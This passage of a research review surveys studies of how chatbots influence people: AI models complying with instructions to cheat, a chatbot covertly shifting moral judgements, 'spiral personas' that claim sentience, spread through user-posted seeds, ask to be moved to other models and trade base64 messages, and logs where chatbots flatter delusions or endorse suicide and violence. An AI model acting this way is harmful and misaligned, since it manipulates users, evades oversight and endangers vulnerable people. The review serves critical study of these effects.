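People who cheat by writing rules have to spell out the lie, whereas with the dial they only have to express an interest in profit and the machine works out the rest. The pattern was much the same in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did. The stakes were tiny, and somebody who turns a dial one notch towards profit may not think of it as an instruction to lie. But that ambiguity would also make such a dial attractive to someone who wanted to cheat without admitting it.

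The results were less alarming when people instructed AI systems in ordinary language, as they now usually do. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other humans. Köbis and colleagues found a larger difference in how often machines and humans complied. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Many human agents reported honestly instead, even though they would have earned more by obeying.

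Another study replaced the dice task with one in which people's earned income was taxed and the tax went to the Red Cross. Humans complied with about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across the two tasks, while the AI models complied with around 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task. People in the tax task also intended machines to declare slightly less of their income than they intended humans to declare (82.9% compared with 85.0%).

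Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models refuse by adding warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked better than general reminders about fairness. Such a ban works only if someone has foreseen that form of cheating. The warnings worked best on GPT-4, and the researchers suspect that developers had trained the three newer models more strongly to please users. All four models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

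People in these experiments behaved worse because the AI let them cheat without explicitly asking for it, and because it complied more readily than a human assistant might have. That is a real danger of flawed systems, but the AI did not persuade anybody, so the experiments don't show what would happen if it proposed the cheating. Most participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves next time, so they had hardly become attached to delegating it.

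### Pushing moral judgements up and down

Participants in the dice games could cheat while still believing that cheating was wrong. Teng and colleagues' two-week experiment measured moral judgement itself. Participants read about eight minor wrongs, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler or a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

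After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it replied in text. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act they had just rated. It tried to raise first ratings below five by asking about matters such as irreversible harm, and to lower those above five by bringing up matters such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. For a rating of exactly five, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four conversations, a second chatbot talked about harmless topics such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

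Participants then rated the same act again, and 47 of the 53 rated all eight acts once more about two weeks later. The table shows average immorality ratings from the people who completed all three rounds. Based on their earlier ratings, the chatbot pushed only 26 of them to judge any of the discussed acts more strictly.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
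| Pushed for a stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed for a more lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The push towards stricter judgement moved ratings by more than a point, and the push towards leniency moved them by about half a point. Neither average crossed the middle of the scale. People who had thought an act was seriously wrong still thought so afterwards, though a little less strongly.

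The ratings of deserved punishment changed much less consistently. Immediately after the conversations, they had shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction, but two weeks later this overall effect was gone. Teng and colleagues also analysed the two directions separately. Punishment ratings rose after the chatbot argued for stricter judgement, though the increase became significant only at the follow-up, and they did not change significantly after it argued for leniency. The chatbot's instructions concerned immorality and not punishment, which may explain why the two ratings changed differently. The difference also suggests that participants had not adopted a new general outlook on wrongdoing, which one would expect to affect both ratings.

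Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but this does not follow, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it as much as one that chats about cats. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

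### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

A more serious problem is how the experiment chose the direction of the push. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, and someone who gives an unusually low rating the first time will tend to give a higher one the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, the direction they would have drifted without it.

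The control ratings in the table do not rule this out. They combine acts that participants first rated high with acts they first rated low, so drift in the two groups would largely cancel out. To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that started above five and those that started below it. Neither control group changed significantly in the few minutes between the first and second ratings, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change did. The immediate effect therefore holds after this check, though only narrowly for the lenient push (p = 0.045).

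The claim that the chatbot's effect lasted two weeks is weaker. The researchers base it on the fact that the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed down. But by then the control ratings that had started above five had also fallen significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, and those that had started below five had risen somewhat. Some or all of the remaining difference could therefore have appeared without the chatbot. The researchers report how the split groups changed from the first rating to the second and from the second to the third, but they do not directly compare the change from the first to the third, which would show how much of the effect remained. For the same reason, their claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks is hard to accept. Choosing the direction of every push at random would have avoided this problem.

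Thinking longer about a manager's favouritism may lead people to a more moderate view, with or without a chatbot pushing them towards it, and the control conversations don't rule this explanation out. Participants had only 13 seconds for their first rating, then spent five minutes thinking about the act in one condition and about an unrelated topic in the other. A neutral conversation about the same act would have separated the effect of the push from the effect of reflection.

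Despite these problems and its small sample of young people, this experiment is closer than the dice games to the case of an AI that tries to change its reader, because the chatbot concealed its goal and adjusted its arguments to each person. It is reasonable evidence that such a chatbot can shift a judgement for a few minutes, but the evidence that the shift lasts is much weaker.

### Ordinary help with a dilemma

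Most people who ask a chatbot about a moral problem use one without secret instructions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied what happens when the chatbot is meant only to help. In a preregistered experiment, one whose plan is set out in advance, 200 American adults each wrote advice for three people with real dilemmas, one at a time. One of the three was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner preferred to stay.

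After each dilemma, participants answered a different set of questions about their values. These measured how much weight they gave to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others. Participants considered the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

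The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal concerns anyway. On a six-point scale, the shift compared with readers of the fixed text was 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, mainly because people put more emphasis on achievement and status. By the end of the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points and were no longer significant.

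It is not clear why all three chatbots moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that commercial models favour the values of rich Western societies, but their experiment did not test this explanation. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the shift may have come from spending more time on the problem. How favourably people rated their chatbot did not predict how far they moved, so a user's good impression of a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it has influenced them.

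A temporary shift can still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer and replies to the employer straight afterwards decides while the shift is strongest. But this is a change in one decision, not corruption in the sense used here, because no measurable effect lasted beyond the next task.

The two studies don't establish that a deliberate push lasts and ordinary help does not, because they differ in too many other ways. Teng and colleagues asked people to judge the same acts again, so a participant who had decided that the manager's favouritism was forgivable only had to remember that decision for the effect to last. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities, using new questions and a new dilemma each time, so an effect could last only if it carried over to something the chatbot had never discussed. Their comparison group also read AI-written text about the same dilemma,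 which is a stricter control than a conversation about pets.

General values usually change slowly, so ten minutes of neutral conversation is unlikely to change them permanently. A person's judgement of a single act is easier to change, but it reveals less about them. To show that an AI can corrupt a person's values, an experiment would need to combine the hidden push with new cases and test people again weeks later, and neither study did this.

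## Chatbot personas that attach to users and spread through them

In the experiments on moral judgement, researchers arranged the conversations and decided what each chatbot should do. People have also become attached to conversational programs outside the laboratory, where nobody had set out to change their minds. Since 2025, some of these people have helped the character they were talking to reappear in other people's chats.

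### Three people who knew it was a program

The earliest case involves ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966), the MIT computer scientist who wrote it, explained in *ELIZA* that the program only looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and applied a matching rule. A rule might replace "I am" with "How long have you been" and repeat the rest of the sentence. He chose a therapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Users themselves supplied any understanding they sensed in the replies.

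Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his recollection that she typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story does not support so strong a claim. She knew beforehand that she was typing to a machine, nothing suggests she forgot, and anyone might want privacy from her employer. The project has not been able to identify her, so her account is missing. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports a more telling detail, that users' sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum had told them how the program worked.

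In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing the company's language model LaMDA for harmful biases, which meant spending a lot of time interviewing its personas. Gorr recounts in *AI & Human Interaction* that one of them claimed to be a person with feelings for whom being switched off would be like death, and Lemoine started to believe it. In the interview he published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) asked the model a leading question. He told it he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. It agreed, as one would expect of a system that produces likely continuations of a transcript.

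Google told him that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty against it. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the company put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, partly because he had hired a lawyer to defend the model's right to exist. After he lost access to LaMDA, he told it in a blog post that he missed it (NPR, 2022). He still held his belief after the conversations ended, and he did not think he had been misled. *Google Engineer Makes Alarming Claim About Chatbot* (Johnson, 2022) quotes him as saying, "I know a person when I talk to it."

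In January 2023, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for years wrote that a chatbot had "hacked" his mind. He had previously dismissed language models as autocomplete and thought Lemoine had gone mad. Then he set up a character called Charlotte with a one-line description, as an artificial general intelligence who was also meant to be an ideal girlfriend. After several days of conversation, he was in love with her and had decided that she was as real as he was, because a human personality might also be a story that a brain tells itself.

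Charlotte asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned, and he could only reply that he had no access to the model's code. He began planning to train another model on their conversations so she could return with a better memory. He came to his senses after he restarted the chat with the same description and the character boasted of manipulating people. Afterward, he found it hard to believe he had accepted any of this, and thought he might have let a real AGI out of its box.

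This case comes closest to corruption because he rejected the beliefs both before and after he held them, but he didn't hold them for long. He says he was depressed and had just left a relationship. He also helped create Charlotte, the persona that captivated him. The website let him regenerate any reply he disliked and continue from the best one, and a commenter who read a sample of the chat pointed out that he changed the subject whenever Charlotte said something that made little sense.

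### What Lopez found on Reddit

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of possible cases, mostly on Reddit, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She did this by hand, in case an AI assistant distorted the results. She came to think that psychosis was the wrong category. Many chatbots had taken on personas with very similar interests, and their users were posting on the personas' behalf. Lopez called them "spiral personas" because they wrote constantly about spirals, along with recursion, consciousness and awakening.

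Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, a few cases over the next three months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had been available since May 2024, so its release cannot explain the timing. The increase also came before the late-April update that many people blamed, which made the model notoriously flattering. It probably began even earlier than the dates of the posts, because people post about an experience after they have had it. Lopez suspects an update on 27 March. Users often credited ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, which arrived on 10 April.

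The people most affected seemed to be heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with a mental illness, a brain injury or some form of neurodivergence, and people interested in mysticism. Lopez did not compare the affected users with ChatGPT users who had never encountered such a persona, so these are impressions, not measured risk factors. She also found grandmothers, teenage boys, successful developers and people who used to sneer at AI enthusiasts among the affected users.

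Lopez says that psychosis is the exception. Many cases struck her as fairly benign, and the outcomes ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. But she considers most of the relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs. When a commenter questioned this, she answered that she had tried to write that most cases were harmless but could not honestly do so. She published few details about individual users' beliefs, partly to protect the users from hostile attention, so readers have to take much of her judgement on trust.

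Her method also limited her to people who posted on Reddit, so she missed anyone who talks to a spiral persona in private, or who tries one for an evening and gets bored. Leaving these people out probably makes the personas look better at recruiting than they are. The survey is good evidence that the pattern exists, but not of how common it is or what share of users come to harm. To measure those, researchers need chat logs of the kind described in the next section.

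### From an awakening to a project

Lopez describes a typical case month by month, but warns that the timing varied widely and the stages did not always come in this order.

- In April 2025, the user comes to believe that their chatbot has "awakened", or that a new being has emerged in it.
- In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit and posts a long manifesto that it has written. Users call the pair a "dyad", and the relationship often becomes romantic. The account's earlier interests fade away.
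- In June, the pair begin a project. They may write texts that bring out similar personas for other people, found an online community, or campaign for AI rights.
- By July, the chatbot is writing nearly everything the account posts. Some users copy messages back and forth so that two personas can talk to each other.
- In August, many people lose interest.

In one exchange between personas, the chatbots switched to base64, a text encoding that people cannot read without a decoder. Lopez presumes the users no longer knew what they were passing on. When she decoded the messages, she was relieved to find that they endorsed non-violence and the preservation of life.

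People had been recovering throughout, most often because the chatbot told them a lie too blatant to believe. The wider decline in August coincided with OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on the 7th. Some users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and after they campaigned for the model's return, OpenAI restored it within days. Others gradually returned to posting about their earlier interests. For those people, the change seems to have depended on continuing the conversation. A few months of changed behavior can still get someone fired or end a marriage, but it is a weaker effect than a change that lasts after the chatbot is gone.

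### How one user's post produces another user's persona

The copying works because a chatbot continues whatever transcript it receives. Users wrote short texts, which they called "seeds", that describe or evoke a certain kind of character. When someone else pastes a seed into a new chat, the most likely continuation is a reply in that character's voice. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o, and got the right kind of persona about half the time. This was an informal test in which she knew what she was looking for and judged the results herself.

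A "spore" is a fuller record of one persona, which lets a user restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Personas may also spread more slowly, because developers train new models on text from the internet, and manifestos that users post today may influence how later models write. Lopez found that many of the manifestos openly had this purpose.

A commenter on the survey had heard about such personas and wanted to study them. The commenter reported spending April to late June in a trance-like state, with boundless energy, little appetite and grandiose ideas, and carrying on with a broken arm without feeling pain. During this time the commenter condensed the persona into a short text, which reportedly brought it back on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, models from four different companies. Models that work through a problem before answering tended to drop the character.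 Nobody has verified this account, and the commenter was also short of sleep, but it resembles the engineer's story from 2023, in which being interested in the phenomenon also did not protect the person from it.

The seeds may carry less information than they appear to. Another commenter compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion brings out a shape the other protein could already take, and a seed might similarly trigger a character the model could already produce. Some of Lopez's observations fit this idea. Users were upset to find that strangers had "stolen" insights that, as far as they knew, had come from their own private chats. A third commenter had recorded similar themes in the output of models from 2023 and 2024.

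The best evidence comes from an experiment that used no seeds. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers altered the internal activity of three language models to push them away from their usual assistant character. When pushed hard enough, two of the models began to write mystical, theatrical prose. If this style is already latent in the models, deleting the seeds from the internet would slow the spread of spiral personas but would not stop new ones from appearing.

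Personas in many separate chats described an "ache", which Lopez interprets as distress at having no continuous existence between conversations. She thought this was the sort of thing one might expect if they were sentient. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous critique, replies that separate reports count as evidence only when the witnesses could not have copied each other. The models learned from largely the same text, and their users were passing phrases between them. The critic suggests training two models that differ only in whether they have seen the spiral writings, then asking both neutral questions about the gap between chats. If the model that had never seen the writings still produced this vocabulary, copying could not be the whole explanation.

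### Misguided altruism

A commenter on the survey argued that Lopez didn't need the idea of parasites to explain what the users did. Someone who believes that their chatbot is sentient and suffering will naturally want to help it, and posting strange texts on Reddit is a small thing to do to rescue a friend. The commenter compared the survey to a study of Christianity that describes people building churches and copying out the Bible but never mentions that they believe what it says.

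Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivate many users, though she thought the chatbots had also inflated their sense of importance. She replied that good motives do not settle the matter, because an ant might feel happy while a parasitic fungus controls it. This fairly answers the claim that willing hosts cannot have parasites. However, her case then depends entirely on whether the users were harmed, which is the part she published the least evidence for.

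The altruism explanation suggests that these users may have changed their beliefs but not their values. Lopez notes that campaigning for AI rights usually matched values the person already held. Such a user has adopted a doubtful factual belief, that the chatbot is conscious and in distress, and has acted on it as a kind person would. If their values haven't changed, the best remedy would be better information about chatbots rather than lectures about their priorities.

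It is even harder to tell whether the personas intended any of this. Lopez considers several possibilities, including a deliberate attempt to prepare for an AI takeover, but thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without malice. Her evidence is what the personas wrote, and a model trained on decades of science fiction can write like a scheming machine whenever the conversation suggests one. She calls the takeover plans she found "very silly". She still regards the persona, not the underlying model, as the agent that pursues goals. The pseudonymous critic objects that nearly all the cases began with one model, so the model must strongly influence which personas appear. The critic thinks the user and the persona are mostly writing a story together that flatters them both.

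### Treating the text as the parasite

Douglas (2026) argues in *Persona Parasitology* that what copies itself is a pattern of text and ideas, which can exist in people as well as in models. The persona is more like a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. A cough helps a virus spread without having aims, and a sincerely kind persona could likewise belong to a pattern that harms people. If he is right, asking a persona about its intentions reveals little about the danger, because even an honest answer would describe the persona rather than the pattern.

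Biologists have found that how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. A parasite that needs its host to stay alive and active for a long time does badly if it disables the host quickly. Douglas applies this reasoning to chatbots.

| How the pattern travels | What it needs from the person | Harm that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | To keep coming back for months | Low, and perhaps some benefit |
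| Posts that recruit other users | To stay well enough to post | Higher, and a public breakdown might even attract attention |
| Text that reaches the training data of later models | To upload it once | Potentially the highest of these three |
| Messages between AIs | Nothing, once people play no part | Unclear, since nothing favours sparing people |

This leads him to four predictions. First, the personas should split into distinct types that suit different routes. Second, features that help with copying, such as a wish for continuity and campaigning for AI rights, should persist, while decorative features such as spirals and symbols change. Third, if companies try to suppress the personas, versions that evade the countermeasures should appear within months. Fourth, mild cases should multiply and severe ones continue, with fewer in between, though he is unsure whether total harm will rise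 or fall.

Lopez's survey contains early signs of Douglas's second and third predictions, such as personas that moved between models and messages in code. These don't count as tests, because she reported them before he made the predictions. He named late 2026 as the time to check the first prediction. If the personas still look much alike by then, or if single personas use several routes at once, he will count that against his theory. A proper check would repeat the survey and sort the personas by route, preferably with sorters who don't know what the theory predicts. The fourth prediction is hard to test from public posts because nobody sees the mild, private cases.

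The decline in August 2025 is a problem for the theory. If the pattern could run equally well on any large model, withdrawing one should not have mattered so much, though Douglas allows that a lineage might die out when a company replaces the model it depends on. A commenter on his essay gave a simpler explanation, in which nothing needs to copy itself. Vaguely spiritual writing is common in training data and appeals strongly to some users, so a model rewarded for approval or engagement will learn to produce it for them. If that is right, the personas should become rarer when developers change what they reward, however many seeds are still in circulation.

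### How a user moves a model away from its trained character

Lopez and Douglas both recommend finding ways to control which persona a model adopts. *The Assistant Axis* describes one such method, which starts by measuring how far a model has moved from the character its developers trained. The researchers used three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost. For each character, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers. They also collected answers from each model behaving normally.

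As a model writes, each of its internal layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for each character, which gave every character a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the ordinary assistant. Reviewers and consultants resembled it most, and bards, ghosts and hermits least. The *assistant axis* is the direction from the average of all the fully played characters to the ordinary assistant.

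The researchers analysed 15,000 messages from simulated users for each model to find out which ones led to the drift in conversations about emotional trouble and AI self-awareness. Models tended to move away from the assistant end of the axis when users disclosed something painful or pressed them to reflect on their own nature or describe their experience. Someone who is lonely, or who suspects that their chatbot is alive, would probably send messages like these. Requests to write in a particular author's voice had the same effect, but requests for editing did not.

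The content of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore depends mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on where it was before. Slow drift can still occur over long conversations because the user's latest message is partly a response to what the model has already said. Some of the drift must then come through the user's messages, although the user in this experiment was another AI model.

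A model that has left its usual assistant character does not necessarily behave badly. Researchers wrote 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played some role, and followed each one with 440 different harmful requests. Replies were more often harmful when the opening had taken the model further from the assistant, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The model was about equally far from the assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

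### Holding the model in place

The researchers then tried to prevent the drift with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum value for a model's position on the axis. Let *h* be a layer's list of numbers for one token, *v* the direction of the axis, and *τ* (tau) the minimum. At each chosen layer, the software replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

where *h*·*v* is the current position along the axis. If the position is 7 and the minimum is 5, the last term is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the term is −2, so the software adds two units of *v* and brings the position back up to 5, assuming that *v* has a length of one. The rest of *h* stays as it was, so the model can still talk about any subject.

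The researchers set the minimum close to the assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts telling the model to play a character who would agree to harmful requests. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried many settings and reported the best, so the figure may be slightly too high.

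They also replayed several long conversations with capping. In one, a user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user a pioneer and said the user was not losing touch with reality, whereas with capping it discussed the idea cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, a user in distress withdrew from everyone else. The uncapped Llama eventually endorsed the user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version treated them as signs of serious distress.

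These replays show only how the model's replies change, because the researchers used the same user messages both times, which came from people or AI models imitating users. A real user who received a cautious answer might calm down, argue harder or switch to another chatbot. Lopez found that personas often encouraged their users to set them up elsewhere. None of the three models was among the most advanced of its time, and none was using step-by-step reasoning.

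Only someone who controls a model's internal workings can cap it, so users of a commercial chatbot depend on its developer to do so, and people who run open models can leave the cap off. Capping also depends on the assistant character being safe. It would do little against a misaligned model that tried to change its readers while behaving like a helpful assistant, because such a model might never leave the permitted range.

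## Influence in both directions in delusional conversations

The user messages in the activation-capping replays were fixed, but a real person's next message depends on the reply they have just read. Some psychiatrists think this can let a person and a chatbot strengthen a false belief between them.

### A delusion shared with a machine

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Suppose someone suspects that their colleagues are plotting against them and tells a chatbot, which replies that the suspicion is reasonable. The person becomes more confident and says so in their next message, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. The researchers use the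 chatbot's "beliefs" only as shorthand for the part it plays, and do not claim that it is conscious.

The hypothesis depends on people giving extra weight to information that supports what they already think, and on sycophantic chatbots supplying it. A friend might lose patience after the fifth conversation about the same colleague. A chatbot is less likely to object, and a user who dislikes how it responds can give it new instructions or start a new chat. If the user also starts to see less of other people, they lose the conversations most likely to correct their beliefs.

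Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people who already have a mental illness. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs from very little evidence, and isolated people tend to use chatbots more. Two of the researchers treat patients in Britain and report similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania. The group acknowledges that much of its proposal is speculative and that it does not know how common the loop is.

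To see whether such a loop could arise, they ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both parts. One copy played an office worker with some degree of paranoia, who always began by saying that the team had not invited them to lunch. A second copy played the chatbot and was told to adopt one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid messages from the user (a regression coefficient of 0.37), and the reverse relationship was slightly stronger (0.45).

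This is reasonable evidence that a language model will pick up paranoia from a transcript and pass it on, but weak evidence about people, because the "user" was a language model and some of the chatbots had instructions to encourage paranoia. A real office worker might ask a colleague about the lunch and learn that the invitation had gone to an old email address.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

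It would be unethical to try to make people delusional in an experiment, so researchers have relied on conversations that people donated afterwards. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses 391,562 messages from 19 people. Many came from a support group for users who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and journalists referred some of the others. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the collection can show what happens in conversations that went badly, but not how often this happens.

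Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. One user tried to found a church after long conversations about psychedelics and supposed discoveries in physics. Another first asked the chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. A third decided that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This user then died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

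Labelling so many messages by hand was impractical, so Moore and colleagues drew up 28 labels and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them. Gemini labelled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or implying sentience, and 37.5% as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. It labelled more than 70% as sycophantic in some way, which overstates how much the chatbots flattered people because the category includes merely summarising what the user has said, as a good listener also does. Such summaries appeared in over a third of all chatbot messages.

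The labels also show some signs that users and chatbots influence each other. The researchers estimate that when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. Romance may keep people talking, but people who want a long conversation may also be more inclined to romance.

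The chatbots were unreliable when a user was in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only about 17% of these cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% in one place and a third in others. Even the lower figure is alarming, because someone who relies on a chatbot to tell them what is real may have nobody else to stop them.

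### A model of influence that fades

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, estimated how much users and chatbots influenced each other, using 390,447 messages from the same kind of donated logs, again from 19 people. They classified each message only by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible. They excluded jokes, fiction and figures of speech. They found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages were delusional.

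A language model also applied this label, reading each message together with the three before it. When it labelled a user's message delusional, a majority of three human raters agreed 67% of the time, and it found 80% of the user messages that the majority considered delusional. For chatbot messages, these figures were 75% and 82%. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.53 for users' messages and 0.60 for chatbots' on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

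Mehta and colleagues assume that every delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely, and that this effect fades. The effect has four pathways, because the person and the AI can each influence the other's later messages and their own. The table gives the average values that best fitted the logs. A turn means one message from whichever side is being influenced.

| Pathway | Starting strength (*β*) | Decay rate per turn (*λ*) | Turns for half the push to fade |
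|---|---|---|---|
| Human to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to human | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 |

The strengths are measured in *log-odds*. If an event has a 20% chance, its odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 0.25, about −1.39. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Statisticians use this scale because they can add any number of influences together without the probability exceeding 100%.

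For each pathway, let *z* be the influence left over from earlier messages, and let *u* be the number of delusional messages that the source has sent since the receiver's last turn. Before each of the receiver's messages, the model updates the influence as follows:

new *z* = (old *z* + *u*) × *e*^(−*λ*)

It then multiplies each *z* by the strength of its pathway and adds the results to a baseline, *α*. For the chatbot's next message, this gives

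log-odds = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

where the first pathway runs from the user to the chatbot and the second from the chatbot to itself. The user's next message has an equation of the same form. The average baseline was −2.57 for chatbots, which is a 7% chance of a delusional message, and −2.98 for users, which is a 5% chance. All influence returns to zero when a new conversation begins.

Suppose a typical user in these logs sends the first delusional message of a conversation. The message's effect on the chatbot starts at 5.68 but decays once before the chatbot replies, which leaves 5.68 × *e*^(−1.51), or 1.25. The log-odds that the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion rise from −2.57 to −1.32, so the probability triples from 7% to 21%.

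If the chatbot endorses the idea, its influence on the user starts at 1.25 and falls to 0.53 by the time the user writes again. The user's own first message adds 0.76. Together they give the user's second message about a 16% chance of being delusional. Without the endorsement, the chance would be about 10%, so one endorsement has a noticeable but modest effect.

If the user changes the subject instead, the chatbot's next reply is still influenced by the user's first message (0.28) and by its own earlier endorsement (0.95). Its chance of endorsing a delusion is again about 21%.

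The user's influence on the chatbot is stronger at first but fades faster than the chatbot's influence on the user. The two become equal after ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86) turns, or about 2.3. From the third message onwards the chatbot's influence is larger, starting at 0.09 compared with 0.06 for the user's. Mehta and colleagues conclude that chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on people than people have on chatbots. This is true of the fitted values, but the chatbot's influence is still brief. It halves in less than one turn, and by the time it overtakes the user's, neither would make much difference on its own.

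### What builds up over a conversation

Small influences can add up if new ones arrive before old ones fade. In these equations, if the source of a pathway endorses a delusion at every turn, its influence levels off at *β* ÷ (*e*^*λ* − 1). That value is 1.6 for the user's influence on the chatbot, 0.9 for the chatbot's influence on the user, and about 4.0 for the chatbot's influence on itself. The chatbot's influence on itself is enough to raise the chance that its next message is delusional from 7% to 81%, even if the user has said nothing delusional.

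The chatbots in the logs did not endorse delusions in every message, so Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much influence was present, on average, when each message was written. The chatbots' influence on themselves averaged 1.09, far more than any other pathway. In about a quarter of chatbot messages it exceeded 2, multiplying the odds of a delusional message by more than seven. Users' influence on themselves was that strong in only 2.8% of their messages. The researchers could still detect a rise in the chatbots' self-influence 17 chatbot messages later. They compare the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning once it is set in motion.

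The averages for chatbots' influence on users and users' influence on chatbots were closer, at 0.38 and 0.24. The chatbots' average is higher partly because they sent more than twice as many delusional messages. The uncertainty ranges largely overlap (0.21 to 0.48 and 0.11 to 0.48), so it is unclear from the logs which side influenced the other more.

The fitted values partly reconcile the flywheel with the experiments on persona drift, in which the user's latest message largely determined how assistant-like the next reply was. A user's delusional message affects the next reply more than the chatbot's own previous message does (1.25 compared with 0.95), but the chatbot's message has the larger effect on the reply after that (0.73 compared with 0.28). The studies also measured different things, and a chatbot can keep repeating a false claim in the calm tone of an ordinary assistant.

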